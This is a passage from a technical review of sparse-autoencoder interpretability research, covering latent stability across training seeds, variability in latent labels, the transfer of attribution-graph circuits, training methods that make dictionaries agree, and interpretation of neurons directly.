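The choice of examples matters far more than the choice of explainer or the wording. When new examples were drawn from the same text, the ten latents with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. This instability doesn't show in the mean detection score, which stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on Pythia across four text collections. Even this small range (0.033) is similar in size to the differences between budgets in Ghosh and colleagues' two ReLU settings (0.012 and 0.038), although the two studies calculate their scores differently.

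These results are less bad than they look, for two reasons. First, some variation between text collections is expected, because a latent for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia than on code, although reliability was also poor between two collections of general web text. Second, the intraclass correlation is low whenever latents are about equally easy to label, because there are then few lasting differences between them to detect.

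The figures also describe the labels' scores, not their content. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the labels stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot. They measured similarity with text embeddings, but the embeddings of unrelated short texts are often fairly similar too, so this result is weak evidence that the labels agreed.

The explainer can matter more than the table above suggests. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao et al., 2026) tested whether a language model could use a label to write text that makes the latent fire. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4o-mini's labels, the defaults on Neuronpedia (a public website for SAE features), scored 21 out of 100, while GPT-5's scored 39. The table's explainers, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, may be too alike to show such a gap. Writing text that triggers a latent is also a harder test than recognising such text.

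Two labels for the same latent can be very different. Neuronpedia's label for one latent was about coding syntax and web development, while the label from the explainer that He and colleagues trained mentioned the programming language Dart and some of its libraries. Text written from the second label activated the latent strongly, and text written from the first didn't activate it at all. If these labels had come from two different runs, a reader might well have concluded that the runs had learned different features.

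Two different labels for a latent can also both be right, because a label based on its strongest examples may cover only part of what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest examples suggest the label "AI self-disclaimer". When they added a large multiple of its decoder vector to the model's activations, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced the disclaimers, though only a minority of these outputs were fully coherent. They found a similar but cleaner switch in Gemma-2-2B.

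There are several ways to reduce or measure this variation:

- *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) resamples the examples many times, labels the same neuron on each sample, and reports how often each concept comes up. The same method would work for latents.
- *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows the explainer ten documents that activate the latent and ten that don't, and asks for the most specific property that separates them.
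- *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe a latent from its decoder vector, without any examples, and the method also worked on dictionaries that it had not seen in training. The draw of examples then can't change the label, but two latents with the same decoder vector and different firing patterns would get the same description.
- *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) leaves out the label. People or language models have to spot the one passage in a set that doesn't activate the latent. On 56 latents, people were right 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with a language model's. If a latent does well on this test but has a low label score, the label is probably at fault.

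Labelling noise is unlikely to explain most of the fall in Song and colleagues' ratings from 8.3 to 1.7, because it also affects closely matched pairs, though it may be somewhat worse for poorly matched latents, whose labels tend to be less accurate. The gap between 8.3 and a perfect 10 is harder to interpret. Labelling each latent twice from separate examples, and rating the two labels the same way, would give the highest score that matched latents could be expected to reach. If that score were also about 8.3, labelling would explain the remaining differences between closely matched latents.

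## Which findings survive a change of dictionary?

Someone who repeats an analysis with a newly seeded SAE won't find all of the same latents, but might still reach the same conclusion. A claim about a circuit can fail in many more ways than a claim that an SAE reconstructs activations well, because the circuit claim depends on several latents and the connections between them, while the reconstruction claim doesn't depend on any particular latent.

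### Removing the unstable latents

Losing the latents that fail to recur matters less if they do very little. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues set some latents in their GPT-2 SAEs to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They then replaced the real activation in GPT-2 with the damaged reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token.

Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, so removing equal numbers of each would be an unfair comparison. Gerasimov and colleagues instead removed $4N$ unstable latents for every $N$ stable ones, and repeated each random draw ten times. This overcorrects for average firing rate, because four unstable latents together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent, but stable latents more often reach very high values when they fire. Removing latents also shortens the reconstruction vector, which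 might disturb GPT-2 on its own, so another version of the test restored the vector's original length at every token.

Removing unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and raised the next-token loss only modestly. Removing far fewer stable latents did much more damage. But the comparison can cover only a small part of the stable group, because removing all of the roughly 1,600 unstable latents in the dictionary corresponds to removing about 400 of the roughly 8,500 stable ones.

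For most uses of SAEs this is good news, because most of what the dictionary captures comes from latents that other runs would also find. It is much weaker evidence for safety work, because the experiment averages over tokens and latents. If removing a latent makes the correct next token one-seventh as likely wherever the latent fires, the loss there rises by about 2. But if the latent fires on one token in a million, the average loss rises by only 0.000002. One important latent among 1,600 would also barely change the average over random draws.

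A latent that detects something dangerous could easily be rare in ordinary text, so a researcher would have to measure its effect on the tokens where it fires to find out whether it matters. Unstable latents may also matter more as a group than individually, because they come from a region of activation space that recurs across seeds.

### Similar spaces without identical features

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn corresponding features. Under the strong form, similarly trained models learn the same features and circuits, while under the weak form they learn the same general principles but implement them differently. The distinction also applies to two SAEs trained on one model. The seed experiments rule out the strong form for whole dictionaries, but the weak form could still hold.

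Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a version of weak universality. They hypothesized that the relations among features are similar across dictionaries even if the features themselves differ. For example, if the features for the months form a circle in one dictionary, they should also form a circle in another, though perhaps a rotated one.

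They compared SAEs from different language models, whose decoder vectors often have different numbers of dimensions, so they couldn't pair latents by cosine similarity. Instead, they ran both models on the same text and paired each latent with the one in the other SAE whose activations correlated most with its own. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no top-activating word in common, and pairs whose latents were matched to a partner that other latents shared. Typically about 20% of pairs remained.

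Two scores measure how similar the remaining decoder vectors are as a set:

- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main directions of each set, looks for weighted combinations of them that correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs, and averages those correlations.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distance between every two features within each dictionary, then measures how well the two lists of distances agree in rank.

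Similarity between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B was highest in their middle layers. SVCCA gave 0.70 there, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features, and RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Most other pairs of layers also scored well above random pairings, except those that included a model's first layer.

Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features that share a topic. The table gives SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each model family. The average score after shuffling the feature pairs is in brackets.

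| Topic | Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |

Every score except the Gemma score for countries was significantly above its shuffled baseline. Some of these groups are small, with just 24 features about emotions in the Pythia comparison, so the scores are probably imprecise.

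Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with SAEs trained on a copy with random weights, as a control. Only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, and those had very low scores. If the similarity came only from patterns in the text, much of it should have appeared with the random copy too.

Two dictionaries can score high on these measures and still contain different features. Suppose that one dictionary is a rotated copy of the other, so that their decoder vectors satisfy $b_i = Ra_i$ for a single rotation $R$. The rotation preserves all distances between features, so both scores are 1, yet the cosine similarity between $a_i$ and $b_i$ could be 0 for every pair. Comparing two models requires ignoring rotation because each model has its own coordinates, but two SAEs on the same model share coordinates, so a rotation between their features is a real difference that these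 scores don't measure.

The Gemma dictionaries score 0.70 on SVCCA, which can stretch some directions and shrink others to improve the fit, but only 0.195 on RSA, which compares the distances between features as they are. The dictionaries therefore have similar broad directions, but the distances between individual features agree only weakly. Both scores cover only the pairs that passed the filters, and filtering can have a large effect. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing many-to-one matches raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

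### Similarity depends on the training budget too

Lan and colleagues usually kept 20% to 30% of pairs with public SAEs, some of which had trained on about 8 billion tokens. With their own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens, they kept only 2% to 4%. They attribute the difference to the shorter training, although the text and the value of $k$ also differed in some comparisons.

Two of the 100-million-token SAEs on Pythia-70M differed only in seed. Their SVCCA score for the same layer averaged 0.376, whereas an SAE compared with itself scores 1. So two dictionaries for one model were less similar than the dictionaries for two different Gemma models. Undertraining is a more plausible reason than any real difference, since both Pythia dictionaries describe the same activations. In a tiny one-layer model trained on children's stories, which is probably much easier to describe, two seeds reached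 0.94 and the average cosine similarity was 0.9.

Later studies have also looked for universal features in other architectures. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They found that most SAE features were similar, and that the circuits for continuing a repeated sequence had analogous structures. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) argues against comparing whole activation spaces with a single score, which can't show which concepts are responsible for the similarity. It instead checks which latents fire on the same tokens in a collection of 10 million tokens.

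*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* trains one dictionary on several models at once. This helps find concepts that the models share, but it doesn't show that separately trained dictionaries would find the same concepts, because the training objective requires a common dictionary.

### Some recurring latents copy a neuron

Two runs agree more strongly when the same individual latent appears in both. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a latent that recurs is often a copy of a single neuron. They studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict the output of a feedforward block from its input. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of the same neuron, usually with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7.

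The percentages below come from their counts of latents with strong matches in another seed.

| Transcoder width | All latents that recur | Neuron features that recur | Other latents that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 30% | 94% | 9% |
| 65,000 | 20% | 94% | 6% |
| 128,000 | 13% | 94% | 5% |
| 256,000 | 8% | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 2% | 91% | 1% |

This gives a simple reason why some latents are reproducible. The neurons belong to the language model, so they are the same for every transcoder, and each run can find them. However, at a width of 1 million, slightly more than half of the recurring latents are not neuron features, although Shabalin and Piotrowski write that only neuron features recur across seeds.

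The other latents also stay closer to their random starting weights. Undertraining could explain part of this, especially in the widest transcoders, where each latent probably has less data to learn from. But Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that these latents match the block's computation less well, measured by how small changes in the block's input affect its output.

A researcher who finds an interesting neuron feature can check it against the model's weights without training another dictionary. The feature may still lack a simple meaning, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. But it may be easier to interpret than the neuron it copies, because neuron features fire about a third as often as their neurons, and neurons are easiest to interpret when they are most active.

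### How much of a circuit transfers?

A circuit is an account of how features at one layer influence features at later layers. Researchers often look for circuits with an attribution graph. Its nodes are latents that fire on a given token, and each connection, or edge, measures how much a small change in an earlier latent would change the score of a later one. For two neighbouring layers, the full table of edges is

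$$W = EJD,$$

where $D$ contains the decoder vectors of the earlier SAE, $E$ contains the encoder vectors of the later SAE, and $J$ describes how the language model turns a small change at one layer into a change at the next. $J$ depends only on the language model and the text, so a new seed changes only $E$ and $D$.

Li used this formula to test whether a graph from one run, A, can be rebuilt from another run, B. Suppose that each decoder vector in A is a weighted combination of decoder vectors in B, so that $D_A = D_BM$, and that the same holds for the encoders, so that $E_A = NE_B$. Then

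$$W_A = E_AJD_A = N(E_BJD_B)M = NW_BM.$$

The graph would transfer exactly, even if no latent in A had a counterpart in B. Real dictionaries satisfy these conditions only approximately, so Li searched for combinations of up to 32 vectors and measured how much of the graph they recovered. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the result is no better than a graph with no edges.

The experiment used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 32$ on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. The table compares runs that differed in both starting weights and data order with a pair that differed only in data order.

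| Part of A's graph to recover | Latents of B available | Method | Different starts | Same start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | All | One-to-one matching | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Whole graph | All | Combinations | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Latents that fire in A | All | Combinations | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Latents that fire in A | Only those that fire in B | One-to-one matching | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Latents that fire in A | Only those that fire in B | Combinations | 0.47 | 0.51 |

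Matching latents one to one recovers little of the whole graph, while combinations of latents recover more than half (0.57). Combinations are flexible enough that they could fit almost anything to some extent, so Li tested several controls. Combinations of randomly chosen vectors scored less than 0.003. Combinations fitted again after a random rotation of B's dictionary scored 0.13, so flexibility explains only a small part of the 0.57.

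However, the combinations are often large. A single vector from the other run could closely fit only 20% of the decoder vectors, and 36% needed between 5 and 32. The score for the whole graph was 0.46 with at most 8 vectors per combination, 0.52 with 16 and 0.57 with 32, so it might have risen with a higher limit. A circuit with a few named latents in one run could therefore have dozens in another, which would make it hard to recognise as the same circuit.

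The score of 0.85 covers only the latents that fire in A, the ones a researcher would normally include in the graph. But a researcher working with B would also include only latents that fire in B, which lowers the score to 0.47. In this more realistic comparison, combinations do only moderately better than one-to-one matching, which scores 0.36.

All of these SAEs stopped training at about 200 million activations, while the overlap between seeds was still rising, so dictionaries trained for longer might transfer better. Li couldn't test this on public SAEs because no public release included a second seed.

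### Why latents near the cut-off matter

When $k$ is 32, the latent with the 33rd highest score gets a value of zero even if its score is almost the same as the 32nd highest, and an attribution graph leaves it out.

Suppose one latent in A corresponds to an equal mixture of two perpendicular latents in B. On one token, the first has the 20th highest score in B and the second has the 35th. Both respond to the token, but only the first fires, so the graph for B includes only half of the mixture. On another token, both might fire, and the graph would include the whole mixture. Such gaps are more likely when a mixture contains more latents, because they all have to fire together.

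To test this explanation, Li restored inactive latents to B's graph, starting with those closest to the cut-off. Restoring the closest tenth recovered 73% of the drop from 0.85 to 0.47, while restoring a random tenth recovered only 11%. So most of the missing connections do belong to latents with relatively high scores.

"Close to the cut-off" describes this group only loosely, though, because a tenth of the silent latents is about 1,600, or 50 times the number that fire. Adding them raises the score to about 0.75, but a graph of that size would be far too large to read. This explains why the circuits differ but doesn't provide a practical way to compare them.

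Even latents with a very close counterpart in the other run don't always fire on the same tokens as that counterpart. At the later layer, when a latent fired and had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, the match fired on the same token 84% of the time. In the other 16% of cases, a node would disappear from the graph even though both dictionaries contain nearly the same feature direction.

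The cut-off also matters within a single dictionary. In Li's own SAEs, setting one latent to zero changed which latents fired at the next layer in 92% of cases. In the usual graph, the set of firing latents is fixed, so its predictions of the new latent values had large errors. Li proposed adding the predicted changes to all scores and then applying the TopK rule again, which reduced the typical error from about 0.84 to 0.05 of the size of the true change.

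More accurate predictions of latents don't necessarily give more accurate predictions of the language model. Li tested both methods on a public pair of SAEs, using sentences where the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. When Li put the predicted latent values back into the model, the new method's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for assuming no change. The latents that start or stop firing add up to a larger change than the one in the model's activation, and a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess. The dictionary's TopK rule, not the language model, therefore causes part of what looks like a change in a circuit.

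### Adding up a circuit can hide its differences

A combined effect can be more reproducible than its parts. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a method that finds a circuit in Gemma-2-2B and averages the circuit's decoder vectors into steering vectors, which researchers add to the model's activations to change its behaviour. The experiment kept the SAEs the same but found each circuit twice, from two draws of examples. For a sycophancy circuit, the two versions shared only 58% of their edges (intersection divided by union), but their steering vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

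The same might happen with a new SAE seed, since averaging many vectors makes each one less important, but this experiment didn't test that. The experiment does suggest that successfully steering a model is weak evidence for the particular circuit behind the steering vector, because a noticeably different set of edges can produce almost the same vector.

### How each kind of conclusion fared

Li's runs allow comparison of several kinds of conclusion on the same dictionaries. The table adds evidence from other studies, which used different models and measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

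| Type of conclusion | Result in Li's runs | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE reconstructs activations well | The range of explained variance across runs was about 0.04 percentage points at one layer and 0.1 at the other | Stable latents account for most of the reconstruction in the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues |
| A concept is present somewhere in a subspace | Combinations of another run's vectors closely fitted 71% of decoder vectors at one layer | Groups of features on one topic had similar arrangements across models in most tests by Lan and colleagues |
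| A named latent represents a particular feature | About 20% of latents had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.9 | Stable latents and their matches usually fire together, as Lim and colleagues found, though this doesn't show that they have the same effect on the model |
| Named latents form a particular circuit | One-to-one matching recovered 0.36 of the graph between latents that fired, and combinations recovered 0.47 | In late layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of graph nodes for all but one of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, so parts of those circuits may be more reproducible |

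## Can training be changed so that dictionaries agree?

Several changes to training make dictionaries from different seeds more alike. Researchers have combined the results of several runs, restricted what a single run can learn, and replaced the encoder with a slower but more accurate procedure. These changes require more computation, worsen reconstruction or leave fewer working latents, and greater agreement doesn't always mean that the features are right.

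### Combining several runs

Many features reappear in most runs, so one approach is to keep those and discard the rest. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors of several GPT-2 SAEs, skipping any vector that had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one already in the pool. They then estimated how often each pooled vector reappeared across the source SAEs. They used the 16,384 most frequent as the starting dictionary of a new SAE, which they trained briefly.

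The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Even with four source SAEs, most of the selected features reappear often. A dictionary built from the least frequent features did much worse, reconstructing activations less well than a randomly initialized SAE given the same brief training. Benchmark scores for the stable dictionary changed little. Concept detection with one latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673 and label accuracy from 0.818 to 0.850, while scores fell slightly on two tests that suppress latents.

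The main drawback is the computation needed for the source runs. The method also discards any real feature that few runs find. Gerasimov and colleagues chose the features because they reappeared in ordinary runs, so some of the stability comes from the selection itself.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combines several SAEs and keeps every latent instead. The simplest method averages the reconstructions of SAEs that differ only in seed. Since each reconstruction is a weighted sum of decoder vectors, this is the same as using one large SAE that contains all the dictionaries. A second method, boosting, trains each new SAE on the error that the previous ones left. On three language models, the ensembles reconstructed activations better and were more stable than a single SAE with the same total number of latents.

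Some of that stability comes simply from combining more runs. A feature with a 30% chance of appearing in one run has a 94% chance of appearing in at least one of eight. An ensemble therefore misses fewer features, but the individual runs are no more reproducible, and the combined dictionary contains many near-copies. Boosting reduces the number of near-copies, but its later latents depend on what the first SAE happened to miss.

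### Restricting a single run

Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on large weights to the usual loss:

$$\lambda_w\big(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2\big).$$

Their decoder vectors have a fixed length of one, so in practice the penalty acts only on the encoder. The large gain in shared latents came with the loss of about 90% of the dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and they leave a comparison with an ordinary SAE of that size to future work.

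Agreement without the penalty was also unusually low. Under 10% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another seed, while Lim and colleagues found that 64% matched in two other seeds at the same layer of the same model, using a similar $k$ and a dictionary half as wide. Longer training might have increased agreement as much as the penalty did.

The penalty also seemed to make latents more useful for steering the model. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. However, this counts only latents with a valid label, and 115 of the 300 penalised latents had none. Counting those as failures lowers the penalised rate to 8.0%.

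Another restriction gives the latents a fixed order. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) builds on Matryoshka SAEs, in which a few nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the activation without the rest. The paper's ordered SAE treats the first $\ell$ latents as a group for every possible $\ell$. Training averages the reconstruction error over these groups, which pushes the most useful features to the front. On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents, the first thousand or so agreed across seeds better than in Matryoshka SAEs, but over the whole dictionary agreement was lower and reconstruction was slightly worse.

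Archetypal SAEs, first developed for image models, require each decoder vector to be close to a weighted average of real activations. Gerasimov and colleagues tried this on text but couldn't get competitive reconstruction. They also changed the loss so that errors in low-variance directions counted more, which reduced the number of unstable latents but substantially lowered explained variance.

To leave fewer equally good solutions, Nelson and colleagues let latents take negative values and penalised overlap between decoder vectors that tend to fire together. They also tested their multi-step encoder with five steps. Each row of the table adds one change to the SAE in the row above.

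| SAE on Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Decoder similarity across seeds | Overlap of firing latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative values | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

All of the improvement here comes from negative values, and it comes with about 7% more reconstruction error. The penalty lowered both kinds of agreement on Pythia-160M, but it raised the overlap of firing latents on the image model DINOv2 from 0.524 to 0.585. It also helped on Pythia when a separate algorithm, rather than the SAE's own encoder, chose which latents to use. So the penalty seems to make the dictionary easier to use consistently, but an ordinary encoder doesn't always benefit.

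### Replacing the encoder

An ordinary encoder scores each latent without considering the others. Suppose two decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and an activation equals the first one exactly. An encoder that uses the same vectors gives the latents scores of 1 and 0.8, so both appear to be present. The correct values are 1 and 0, because the first latent alone reconstructs the activation. If the encoder makes this mistake, training updates the wrong decoder vectors.

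*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by removing the encoder. Its method, ConSDL, repeats three steps for each batch of activations.

First, it searches for the best latent values $a$ for each activation $x$, given the current dictionary $W$ and offset $b$:

$$\min_{a\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert x - Wa - b\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1.$$

The search takes many small steps. Each step moves the values in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, then subtracts a small amount from all of them and sets any negative ones to zero.

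Second, ConSDL keeps the few latents that the penalty $\lambda$ selects but recalculates their values without the penalty, because the penalty makes those values too small.

Third, ConSDL holds the values fixed and updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. An extra loss term discourages duplicate latents. For each firing latent, ConSDL finds the most similar other latent that fires on the same activation. If their cosine similarity $s$ exceeds a chosen margin $\mu$, this term adds $(s-\mu)^2$ to the loss.

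Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on artificial data with 3,072 to 12,288 known features in 768 dimensions, about 60 of them active at a time. In some settings all features were equally common, and in others a few were much more common than the rest. ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, while ordinary TopK SAEs did well only in the easier settings. When features were equally common, the TopK SAEs' mean similarity to the true features was 0.98 for 3,072 features but 0.23 for 9,216, which is not far above chance.

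A better search for latent values helps little if the dictionary is wrong. When Choi and colleagues kept the trained TopK dictionaries and recalculated only the latent values, the correlation with the true values rose from 0.86 to 0.95 for 3,072 features but stayed at 0.05 for 9,216 features.

The improvement on real activations was smaller. Across GPT-2, Pythia-160M and two image models, ConSDL's mean decoder similarity between seeds was 0.84, and the mean correlation between matched latents' values was 0.78. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six SAE types, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best SAE type on each measure. ConSDL therefore mainly improves agreement on when and how strongly latents fire. Reconstruction quality was similar to that of the SAEs, but training takes more computation. Choi and colleagues haven't tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

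*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes BeFOND, another method without an encoder. It also adjusts the dictionary updates so that rare features can learn as quickly as common ones. On Gemma-2-2B, a BeFOND dictionary with 524,000 latents trained on about 6 million tokens matched the concept detection of Gemma Scope SAEs trained on 8 billion. If its features also settle that quickly, the slow learning of rare features is partly due to the training method, and a larger budget isn't the only remedy. But Vafaii and colleagues mainly measured recovery of known features and benchmark scores, so their results don't show whether different seeds agree sooner.

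### Agreement can come from shared mistakes

A constraint can make dictionaries agree by making them all wrong in the same way. In the extreme case, if a researcher fixed all the decoder vectors in advance, every run would have the same dictionary, but it would contain nothing learned from the model. Benchmarks might not reveal the problem, because dictionaries held close to random directions score almost as well as ordinary ones on several tests.

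Milder constraints can have a weaker form of this effect. A weight penalty that makes most latents inactive may leave only features that are easy to find, and anchoring all runs to the same data points limits them to the same set of possible features.

Wang and colleagues generated artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, some much more common than others. They compared each SAE with SAEs trained from other seeds and with the true features.

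| SAE type | Similarity between seeds | Similarity to the true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The TopK SAEs were more similar to each other than to the truth, so they must have shared some mistakes. They also agreed with each other more than the Matryoshka SAEs with fixed groups did, but were slightly further from the truth, so choosing between the two types by agreement alone would have favored the worse one.

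The ordered SAEs improved on both measures, and their remaining errors look independent. If each latent has a cosine of 0.81 with its true feature and the errors of two runs are unrelated, the expected cosine between the runs is $0.81^2$, or about 0.66, which matches the table. But this test suited the method, because the true features had a clear order of frequency. Training also froze latents one by one as they settled, which Wang and colleagues didn't do on Gemma-2-2B. In a second artificial test, the ordered SAEs were about as consistent as the others and had higher reconstruction error.

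Duplicate latents can also inflate agreement. Choi and colleagues trained a version of ConSDL without the term that discourages duplicates. On the image model CLIP, removing the term raised the decoder similarity between seeds from 0.78 to 0.85. It also made the dictionary less useful, because 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates, compared with one in the full method.

Across all of Choi and colleagues' artificial settings and methods, decoder agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true features. This is evidence that agreement is informative, but the figure combines easy and hard data, and easy data raise both scores for almost any method. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a constraint that raises agreement on one dataset will also improve recovery of the true features. Choi and colleagues note that agreement doesn't establish recovery.

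The studies differ in how directly they address this objection.

| Method | Data with known features? | What the main scores compare |
|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty (Jedryszek and Crook) | No | Runs with each other, plus steering and benchmarks |
| Pooled latents (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Not for the pooled dictionaries | Pooled features with ordinary runs, plus benchmarks |
| Ensembles (Gadgil and colleagues) | No | Runs with each other, plus reconstruction and benchmarks |
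| Ordered latents (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Runs with each other and with the true features |
| Negative values and overlap penalty (Nelson and colleagues) | Yes | Runs with each other |
| ConSDL (Choi and colleagues) | Yes | Runs with each other and with the true features |
| BeFOND (Vafaii and colleagues) | Yes | Learned features with the true features, plus benchmarks |

Nelson and colleagues' scores don't directly measure recovery of the true features, but their best SAE's near-perfect agreement and reconstruction on artificial data make such recovery very likely. For all of these methods, a good result on artificial data is weaker evidence about language models, because the artificial data are sums of a few straight directions, as the methods assume. If a language model represents some concepts as curved surfaces, a method could recover every artificial feature and still divide those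 surfaces in a consistent but misleading way.

### Predicting stability from one run

It takes less compute to leave training unchanged and estimate which latents another run would find. Lim and colleagues used one SAE and about 1.3 million tokens of text to calculate six statistics for each latent. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate latents that had matches in both other seeds from those that had matches in neither.

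The classifier had an AUROC of 0.869, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one. The table shows the AUROC for each statistic alone and how much the full classifier's AUROC drops without that statistic.

| Statistic | Score alone | Loss when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding (mean cosine with the ten nearest neighbours) | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Increase in reconstruction error when the latent is removed | 0.802 | 0.002 |
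| Mean value when the latent fires | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Fitting the classifier requires training several seeds once, but it can then work on other models. Fitted on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M, where a classifier fitted on that model's own labels scored 0.852. On GPT-2, it scored 0.414, worse than chance, until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range. It then scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier fitted on GPT-2's own labels. They haven't tested other layers or SAE types.

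The classifier is better suited to ranking latents than to confirming that a particular one is stable. Lim and colleagues left out latents that matched in only one of the two other seeds, and these are probably the hardest to classify. The classifier also predicts agreement between seeds, so it would rate a mistake as stable if it appeared in every run.

Crowding strongly predicts stability, which seems to conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' account of unstable latents as different choices within a shared region. The two would be consistent if crowded latents only appeared stable because some neighbouring vector passed the 0.7 threshold.

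Lim and colleagues' activation test is evidence against this, because even the most crowded latents fire on the same tokens as their matches. The classifier's score also stayed almost the same, at 0.872, when latents needed an activation correlation of at least 0.5 to count as stable.

As a second check, they randomly rotated the other seed's dictionary, which preserves its crowding but removes any real correspondence between the two dictionaries. They then labelled the closest matches as stable, and crowding predicted those labels no better than chance.

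These tests show that crowded latents recur, but the activation test covers only latents that already had a match, while Gerasimov and colleagues' account is about latents without one. Both findings can hold if runs learn the same dense clusters of related features but different directions elsewhere in the shared region.

### Reading neurons directly

A language model's own neurons don't depend on an SAE's seed or training budget. Each neuron in a feedforward block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, but several studies from 2026 argue that this problem is smaller than it seemed.

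*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feedforward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. It estimates that about 90% have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize.

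*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

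Individual facts are still spread over many neurons, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a researcher could read the fact from them but would need to examine a large group.

That group may also grow with the model. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

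In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

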